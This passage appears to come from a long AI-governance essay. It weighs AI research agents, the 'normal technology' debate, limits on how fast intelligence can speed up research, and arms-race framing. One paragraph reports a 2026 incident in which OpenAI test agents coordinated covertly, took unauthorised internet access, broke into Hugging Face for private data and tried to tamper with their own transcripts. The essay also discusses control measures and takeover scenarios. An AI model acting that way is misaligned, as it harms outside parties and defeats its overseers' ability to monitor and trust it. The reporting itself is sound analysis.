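The findings probably apply in part to governance research. It requires less engineering, which the agents did well, and a great deal of judgement, which they lacked. But much of it is reading and comparing documents, and the agents' literature reviews impressed the graders. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. A think tank need not leave an agent alone for six days, and a researcher who checked on it every few hours could send it back to approaches it had dropped too soon. The experiment is therefore better evidence against handing whole projects to AI than against using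 it under close supervision.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested the narrower skill of judging critiques of arguments. They collected 951 critiques on subjects such as ethics, politics and AI safety, rated them by hand, and asked models to rate them too. In one example, someone tries to derive a moral duty from two factual premises: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise is only about what she believes. The human raters gave it 0 to 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

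Newer and larger models generally did better. On a measure of how badly a model misranks critiques, random guessing scored 0.173 and GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080. Settings that make a model reason for longer hardly helped, perhaps because companies train this reasoning mostly on mathematics and code. The scores are more than a year old, so current models may be considerably better. The scores could also overstate the models' ability, since weak critiques more often came from AI and a model might recognise the style. The test measures how closely a model agrees with a few thoughtful people, mainly Cooper, so a good score does not prove that the model is right.

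### Thirty months of research, three months of diplomacy

Suppose a tool makes a research team ten times as productive and becomes available three months before governments must decide on a treaty. The team can do 30 months of work in that time, but diplomats still have only three months to negotiate, and may have less because they need a draft to work from. If a usable draft would ordinarily take ten months of research, the team can finish it in one month, which leaves two for negotiation.

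A hundredfold speed-up would produce the draft in about three days, but diplomats would gain less than a month. If the tenfold tool arrived three months earlier, they would have five months instead of two. This supports Forethought's emphasis on when such AI arrives. But a team that started working without AI ten months earlier would have the draft ready the day the tool arrived. Diplomats could then use all three months, while the tool checked the draft for flaws.

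Checking the work could also slow it down. If reviewing a piece of research takes a fifth of the time a person would need to produce it, a team that reviews everything can go at most five times faster, however fast the tool is. The 30 months of research then shrink to 15. Skipping the review would restore the speed but risk missing the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect to be hardest for reviewers to spot.

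If AI progress stayed at today's pace, a tool that came three months late would rarely cost much.

### What to prepare now

Writing precise questions takes little effort, and they will still be useful when better models arrive. "How should countries verify a treaty?" is too broad to give an AI much guidance, whereas "What share of hidden training runs would monitoring of electricity use detect?" has a testable answer. Forethought recommends automating tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within reach of current systems. A precise question isn't enough, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had questions written by experts and still failed.

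Evaluations would show which tasks AI is ready for. Researchers could repeat the experiment with unpublished policy papers, mixing in human-written ones so that graders don't know which ones AI wrote. They could also collect ratings of arguments. Forethought thinks training would need dozens of times more ratings than Cooper and colleagues collected. Their 1,458 ratings would take about 240 hours at ten minutes each, so thirty times as many would take about 7,300 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. This would cost very little compared with $100 million for computing. Finding raters with good judgement would be harder, and Forethought suggests graduate students in fields such as philosophy.

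Computing power may be difficult to get during an intelligence explosion, when AI companies will want it for their own research. Forethought therefore proposes securing commitments now to rent future chips and get priority access to new models. An option to rent later seems better than buying much computing power today, because people couldn't yet use it well. At $3,000 a project, $100 million would pay for about 33,000 projects like those Kirgis and colleagues ran. If each project took an expert two days to review, reviewing them all would take about 300 years of work, so a funder who reserves chips should also plan for reviewers.

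David Africa, who helped grade one of the AI-written papers, draws a similar conclusion about alignment research. As projects become easier to carry out, he expects senior researchers who can choose good directions to become much more valuable, and he wants funders to support them instead of more people to implement projects.

Researchers can more often put off building elaborate software around today's models, since the next model may make it obsolete. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their setup after early failures, it made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't fix the main problems. Software is still worth building now if researchers need it immediately or if it helps them collect data for later systems.

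Officials also need experience with AI advice before they have to rely on it. Forethought suggests seeking soft commitments from decision-makers to use such advice where appropriate, but a promise to use an unknown future tool wouldn't mean much. A foreign ministry could instead try current tools on a routine fisheries agreement, where its experts know the subject well enough to catch mistakes.

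## The objection that AI spreads too slowly for these agendas

Some critics expect most of the economy to adopt AI slowly, so that even very fast progress in AI laboratories would not change the world quickly. A foreign ministry that tries out AI on a fisheries agreement, for example, may take years to trust it with anything important. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will take decades to unfold, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

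### From a better model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four things that people often group together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. A company can release a model to everyone on the same day, but that speeds up only invention and innovation.

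Safety concerns slow the later stages wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the tool had been using the doctor's diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

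Organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when safety isn't an issue. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI also has to learn from the world it will work in. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Much of the knowledge in a company is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

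Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold however fast AI methods improved, because they expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from its use rather than its development. If serious harm can start inside the company that builds a system, slow diffusion gives much less protection.

### What the adoption figures show

A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. But most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Use has grown a lot since, but a daily user may ask only one short question a day, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much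 work has changed.

The wider economy had not visibly changed by May 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor published a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay was a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market. Thompson pointed out that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

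Programmers adopted AI early, so software is a good place to look for faster change. But the growth in Anthropic's merged code doesn't show how much the company's output of useful software has grown. A June 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues that coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't.

This is much stronger evidence against predictions that AI would already have caused mass unemployment than against an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects AI companies to automate their research in 2028 has no reason to expect unusual economic growth in 2026.

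### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risk depends on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They reject the single scale of intelligence that writers on superintelligence often use, which places future AI far above animals and people. They argue that people gained power through tools and knowledge, since humans today differ little in biology from their prehistoric ancestors yet can alter the climate. They see AI as another such tool, so they think AI systems should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than those people.

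Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. Greater capability could give an AI system more power, and enough power could end human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to align the systems' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on stopping capable systems from gaining power, using methods borrowed from ordinary engineering. Developers can give each system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and shut it down automatically when it passes a safety threshold.

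This works only while people contribute something. In chess, a human partner can do little better than defer to the program. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to become like chess in this way. But if AI research did, people would be in charge in name only, of a process they could no longer improve or judge.

As tests of their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions look less likely to hold than they did in April 2025. Within a year, Forethought was describing AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones, which still falls short of outperforming them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI changed more minds than coached champion debaters did. But the participants gave only a few pence of a bonus to charity,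 and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave away £20, because people often donate willingly.

### Delays that intelligence cannot remove

To gain power over the physical world, an AI system may need knowledge that nobody has yet, and finding it takes experiments, which take time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer and the University of Tartu tries to estimate how much of that time intelligence could save. Luuk treats research as a series of tests and assumes that intelligence affects only which idea the researcher tests next, not how long each test takes.

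In his model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas would work, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r. Suppose one idea in a hundred would work, an ordinary researcher has β = 0.1, and a superintelligence has β = 0.9. The researcher's tests then succeed 10.9% of the time, and the superintelligence's 90.1%. If each test takes a month, the researcher waits about nine months on average for a success and the superintelligence about five weeks, so the superintelligence is 8.3 times faster. If good ideas were rarer, its advantage would grow, but never beyond ninefold (0.9/0.1). If half the ideas would work, its advantage would be only 1.7-fold, because random picks would often succeed too.

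In Luuk's simulations, the superintelligence was 1.8 to 8.9 times faster than the ordinary researcher. When each test took a hundred times longer, even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed nearly a hundred times as long to finish.

The ninefold limit depends on how good ordinary researchers are assumed to be. If they pick the best idea only 0.9% of the time, the limit rises to a hundredfold, and the simulated superintelligence was up to 55 times faster. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration and does not estimate β for real scientists. The model also doesn't let a superintelligence run many tests at once, or design one experiment that rules out dozens of ideas. On parallel tests, Luuk replies that many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, which is true but doesn't show how much time such tests could still save.

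Even a ninefold speed-up would be alarming. It would compress nine years of laboratory work into one, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. Luuk would still call this slow, because his argument concerns takeoffs of a couple of weeks or less.

The argument applies best to new drugs, materials and weapons that need a lot of laboratory work. It applies poorly to hacking, where an attempt takes seconds, and Luuk accepts that a purely digital escalation could be fast. It also doesn't apply if the dangerous equipment already exists and an AI only needs access to it. AI research falls in between, since a small coding experiment may take minutes and a training run may take months.

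Luuk would therefore restrict what AI systems can do and know rather than how intelligent they are. Dangerous actions could require approval from several people or a physical key. Suppose a job takes a person ten days, nine of them spent on dead ends, and takes an AI one day because it avoids those dead ends. If both must also wait five days for approval, the person needs 15 days and the AI six, so the AI's speed advantage falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold. In Luuk's simulation of digital work, these waits reduced the advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. He acknowledges that companies have commercial reasons to remove such delays.

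### An explosion inside a few companies

Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion can accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories, because the explosion would take place in AI companies, which adopt AI unusually fast, partly because their staff build the tools they use. AI has already become better at AI research without hospitals having to change their procedures. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks lasting only seconds in 2023.

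It is less clear that companies would keep the results to themselves. Among the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The advantage of withholding such models from competitors came up in 12 of the 25 interviews. Another reason to withhold them, raised in ten interviews, is that computing power is limited and a chip that serves customers can't do research at the same time. But companies' need for money, which is a reason to release the models, also came up in ten interviews, and one startup founder said that companies have to raise another $20 billion every year.

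Slow diffusion affects the laboratories indirectly, because if customers adopt AI slowly, revenue grows slowly and companies can buy fewer chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts against an intelligence explosion that needs far more hardware, but has little bearing on one that runs on chips the companies already own.

Cyberattacks don't depend on customers adopting AI. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on tests of hacking ability. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an AI system must prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential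 decisions, but these agents took access that nobody had given them. The incident was far from a catastrophe, and better isolation might have prevented it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on security around the model. But OpenAI failed to isolate the agents despite being one of the most experienced AI companies in the world.

In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that slow diffusion supports only their argument about jobs. Attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so the essay's argument about misuse rests on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. This greatly limits the scope of this section's objection, which readers who know only the phrase "normal technology" may miss.

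The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about its limits irrelevant. Critics can reply that a brilliant system in a data centre still has to persuade people, hire them or build something before it can act elsewhere. According to Luuk, a catastrophe within weeks would require the system to have enough knowledge or a fast way of getting it, then quickly gain control of something dangerous and misuse it at once. Banks, armies and power companies can interrupt this sequence by requiring independent approval before anyone gains such control.

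That defence is much weaker against people who already have authority. A president who commands obedient military robots doesn't need to trick anyone into handing over control. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay gives little reassurance about this case.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers, or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies will fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive, as it would under MIRI's 16-chip limit. Restrictions would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of those products. Power would be concentrated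 in the companies and agencies allowed to have the models.

They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They would counter AI-written phishing emails with better filters and browsers. Their second essay proposes guarding against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA more closely and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would also help against terrorists who don't use AI. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the AI-assisted security testing that technology companies already have. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited from free access to these tools.

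The essay describes three features that make a government intervention extraordinary: restricting people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdening companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and bypassing normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. A worldwide halt would clearly have the first two, though a legislature could approve it in the ordinary way. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to justify limits on freedom, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to base their estimates on.

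Some argue that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so nonproliferation can give defenders only that much time. During an intelligence explosion, the same delay would deny attackers far larger advances, but hospitals would have no more time to install defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is in tension with their account of slow diffusion. Resilience requires thousands of schools, hospitals and local agencies to adopt new defences, which takes them longer than it takes attackers to adopt new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves explained why such organisations are slow. They also concede that the US government is bad at coordinating this kind of work and that even widely supported measures have not led to concrete federal action. These are reasons to try harder if AI progress is steady, but if it accelerates sharply, temporary limits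 on access may be the only way to give defenders enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that restricting access might help in the short run.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*.

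Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* group that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds what they call strong AGI, and that it would not be normal after that. Strong AGI could do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or lost its usefulness if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They think this unlikely because such a system would have to learn from extended use in the real world. The *AI 2027* group expects companies to build it by automating AI research.

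Most importantly for governance, both sides agree that rapid gains in capability inside a company would be dangerous if outsiders didn't know about them, and that governments should watch for such gains. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these gains will happen, but they don't claim that slow diffusion would make them safe.

The *AI 2027* group has since moved its dates later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the group began writing. At publication in April 2025, the median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and their co-author Thomas. By November they were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Thomas. All three still expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so they haven't conceded the point about diffusion by moving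 their dates.

In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan kept his main forecast that the transformation will take decades. But he and Kapoor have acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would also significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would be better evidence about diffusion than a benchmark score, because it has to cope with badly designed websites and other people's mistakes.

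### Which agendas lose most

Slow diffusion does the most damage to agendas in which a lead in software quickly becomes a lead in everything else.

| Agenda | What would have to happen quickly | If AI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing up space resources | Robots build factories, launchers and solar collectors | Loses most of its urgency |
| A national superintelligence project | A software lead becomes economic or military dominance | Much weaker, unless hacking alone is decisive |
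| Political rights for digital minds | People run enormous numbers of conscious copies | Less urgent, though cruelty to a few would still matter |
| Preventing coups | AI replaces soldiers and officials | More time to write rules, but most of the danger remains |
| A halt | AI becomes able to escape or seize power before it is widely used | Little change for those who expect this |
| Better collective reasoning | Officials and voters use AI tools | A stronger reason to start early |
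| Visibility into AI companies | AI speeds up research inside them | Little change |

Slow diffusion weakens the case for the national project more than its supporters usually admit. The project is meant to turn a lead of a few months into lasting security, but an army that takes ten years to buy new equipment and learn to use it can't exploit so short a lead. A rival would have time to copy the software. If the rival's leaders believe diffusion will be slow, they also have less reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

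The objection is weaker against the agenda on coups, because gradual change can still be dangerous. A legislature with thirty years to write rules for automated police could still fail to write them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Electricity never made it possible to replace soldiers who might disobey an illegal order. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic decline among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology.

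## Whether the framing encourages arms races and security control

A government that believes the first superintelligence will decide who rules the world may race to build it, or attack a rival that seems about to. It would have little reason to fear a rival's lead of a few months if it expected AI to spread slowly. Either belief can guide policy even if it is wrong, so some critics worry more about how officials will respond to researchers' forecasts than about whether the forecasts are accurate. Researchers who describe superintelligence as a prize that only one country can win may make countries more likely to compete for it.

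### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization begins when someone with authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something people value faces a threat to its survival. If an audience whose support matters, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as spending in secret or conscripting citizens. The theory leaves aside whether the threat is real, since a country can treat a serious danger as routine or a minor one as an emergency. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to settle issues through ordinary politics but accepted that some threats, such as an invading army, justify emergency measures.

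Aschenbrenner's essays fit this pattern closely. He told American officials that the survival of the free world was at stake, and he called for a government project under tight security. MIRI's warnings have the same structure, but the threat is AI itself and the potential victim is humanity. Aschenbrenner presents China as the enemy, whereas MIRI sees it as a necessary partner. Both kinds of warning can still justify exceptional control at home. MIRI, for example, proposes limits on research and chip ownership.

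*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews academic and policy writing that compares today's rivalry to the US-Soviet one. It finds that securitization largely drives the comparison, because state actors and policy commentators see AI as key to national security and ideological competition.

### The chain of events critics fear

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of actually having one. They thought the two together could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still asking how to discuss an AGI race, and what could replace the arms-race framing, in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute in 2019. One of the slides notes that "beliefs matter". The critics' full argument has four steps:

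1. Researchers describe superintelligence as a decisive prize.
2. Officials adopt the description and treat AI as a contest for national survival.
3. Rival governments notice, and start or speed up their own projects.
4. Each side neglects safety and hides its research, because it now really is in a race.

Some writers present advanced AI as a route to military superiority. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage" and a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Other researchers are more careful, including Chan and colleagues, who present a decisive lead as only one possible outcome.

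### Whether officials got the idea from researchers

The idea of an AI race with China is older than most officials' interest in superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces it to 2017, when China's State Council said it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon found the idea useful. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for more defence spending, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about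 $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Researchers had more influence under President Biden. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, was among several people credited with key work on the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped policy and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. After ChatGPT appeared, the ideas of short timelines, fast takeoffs and decisive strategic advantage became popular among American policymakers. Transformer's account is somewhat more credible because it criticises its main funder, the same foundation under a new name. But its author wrote the underlying study with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent sources.

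Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, since officials and researchers may use the same words for different reasons. Personal connections between them are better evidence, and so is a policy that follows the researchers' reasoning even when doing so costs powerful companies money.

| American decision | Evidence of influence from research on AGI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports, October 2022 | A former existential-risk researcher helped prepare them, and they cost chip companies sales | Concern about China's military and a wish to keep a general lead in technology |
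| A commission's call for an AGI "Manhattan Project", November 2024 | It came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays and made the same comparison | The commission's job is to look for security risks in relations with China |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Little: it declares a race for dominance but seeks wide use of American products | Exports and lighter regulation |
| Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions | None: the sales give the supposed rival more computing power | Nvidia's revenue, and a wish to keep China using American chips |

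The Trump administration's position shows that the word "race" can be misleading. The administration begins its Action Plan by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. An official who believed that superintelligence would decide the race would hardly want to sell advanced chips to the other side. Katzke and Futerman, writing in December 2024, also thought that the case for racing to superintelligence had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy.

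Researchers seem to have influenced some important decisions, especially on chips, but they don't seem to have created the idea of an AI race. Lobbyists who use that idea to oppose regulation don't need a theory of superintelligence. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says people in Washington know that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done.

### What China appears to pursue

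Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China doesn't appear to be racing now, but fear it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold.

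Chinese official documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI also suggests a general-purpose technology more than a machine that surpasses people.

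A government would not announce a secret project in a five-year plan, so China's actions are better evidence of its intentions. Transformer reports no concerted attempt to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a large state project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies spend far less than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so low spending could reflect a lack of chips as well as a lack of interest. Better algorithms could also let China begin a serious attempt later with less hardware.

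There is stronger evidence that China responds to American chip controls than to American speeches. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Neither source shows that China has begun racing to superintelligence. Rhetoric may matter too. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said its opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark can't establish how Chinese policy works, but race talk could plausibly weaken advocates of caution in the other country.

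### Whether safety and openness suffer

American companies have repeatedly used China as an argument against safety rules. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare describes lobbyists making the same case for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate nonetheless voted 99 to 1 against such a moratorium in July 2025. A company that cites China when opposing a rule might have opposed it anyway because of the cost.

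Race talk could reduce openness more directly. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government that expects to fight China with AI weapons has good reason to guard its best systems even from third countries, which might leak them. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy would also make it harder to meet the demands, described earlier, for visibility into AI companies.

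Lawfare's contributors think the race metaphor is wrong as well as harmful, because military AI development has no finish line and competitors quickly copy one another's knowledge. People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that it might create something like a finish line if the leader gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. This is the familiar disagreement about takeoff speed and diffusion. Researchers who apply the metaphor to today's ordinary product competition assume one side is right without giving reasons.

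Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the related complaint that superintelligence takes attention from present harms. It argues that governments set up task forces for hypothetical systems while rules on workplace surveillance fall behind. Its American example, an executive order by Biden, lasted only until Trump's first day in office, so any priority given to hypothetical systems there was not secure.

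### How the same premise supports restraint

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know this, and care mainly about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they count against racing. They say a country that races faces three dangers. Its rivals may attack before it finishes. If it finishes, it may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could end democracy at home.

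A state racing to build superintelligence could avoid the first danger only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The second is unlikely because the project would be so large. In the third case, the race is close and victory is far from certain.

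Katzke and Futerman therefore call this a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. The invented payoffs below show how the dangers turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

| Your country's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
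|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 if all goes well, otherwise 0 | 2 |

If racing alone were safe, it would be worth 12 instead of 10, and both countries would race. But if the racer has an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it gets past all of them only about 51% of the time, so racing alone is worth 6.1. Holding back is then the better choice if the country thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. Race talk can lead a country to race just by lowering that estimate. If each danger has only a 5% chance of occurring, however, racing alone is worth 10.3, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Whether cooperation is in a country's own interest therefore depends on how large its leaders think the dangers are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest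 could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

The conclusion holds only if governments can verify that others are holding back. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This looks doubtful because companies now build their most advanced systems in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, and use those systems to do their research.

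People who favour racing could accept the three dangers and still think the United States must try. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says they would have to show that an American attempt at a decisive advantage remains the best option after counting the reactions it would provoke from rivals and allies. AI Impacts similarly distinguishes people who happen to be rushing from a situation that rewards rushing, and only the second would justify giving up on coordination.

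### Mixed evidence from autumn 2026

Official use of the word "superintelligence" grew quickly in September 2026, but governments did not use it only to justify a race. Rendall and colleagues note that on 14 September the *New York Times* quoted Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that the following week 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

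Three days after that rejection, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Talk of a race evidently did not prevent the two governments from agreeing to meet, but agreeing on limits would be much harder.

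On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Self-policing is close to the opposite of the emergency powers that securitization theory would lead one to expect. The theory better fits Trump's decision on 4 October to name Jay Clayton head of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton is the head of national intelligence, according to Gizmodo's headline, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). His appointment could bring secrecy and military priorities into AI policy, but by itself it is little evidence of what powers the new body will have.

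Some company leaders also began to emphasize international cooperation. In 2024 Amodei proposed that allied democracies develop AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips. In September 2026 he called for pacing AI development, and he, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. In August, however, Zuckerberg still recommended measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

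None of this shows that researchers' warnings caused the change. The UN-backed scientific panel on AI cited July's break-in at Hugging Face when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The incident gave governments a reason, independent of any forecast, to talk about losing control of AI.

### How to warn officials

If researchers stopped discussing superintelligence, companies would still compete to build it, and officials would hear about it mainly from executives and defence contractors. Officials need some warning to prepare, but a warning can also increase the danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but will also be less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A warning could be worse than none if it convinces officials only that the winner takes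 everything.

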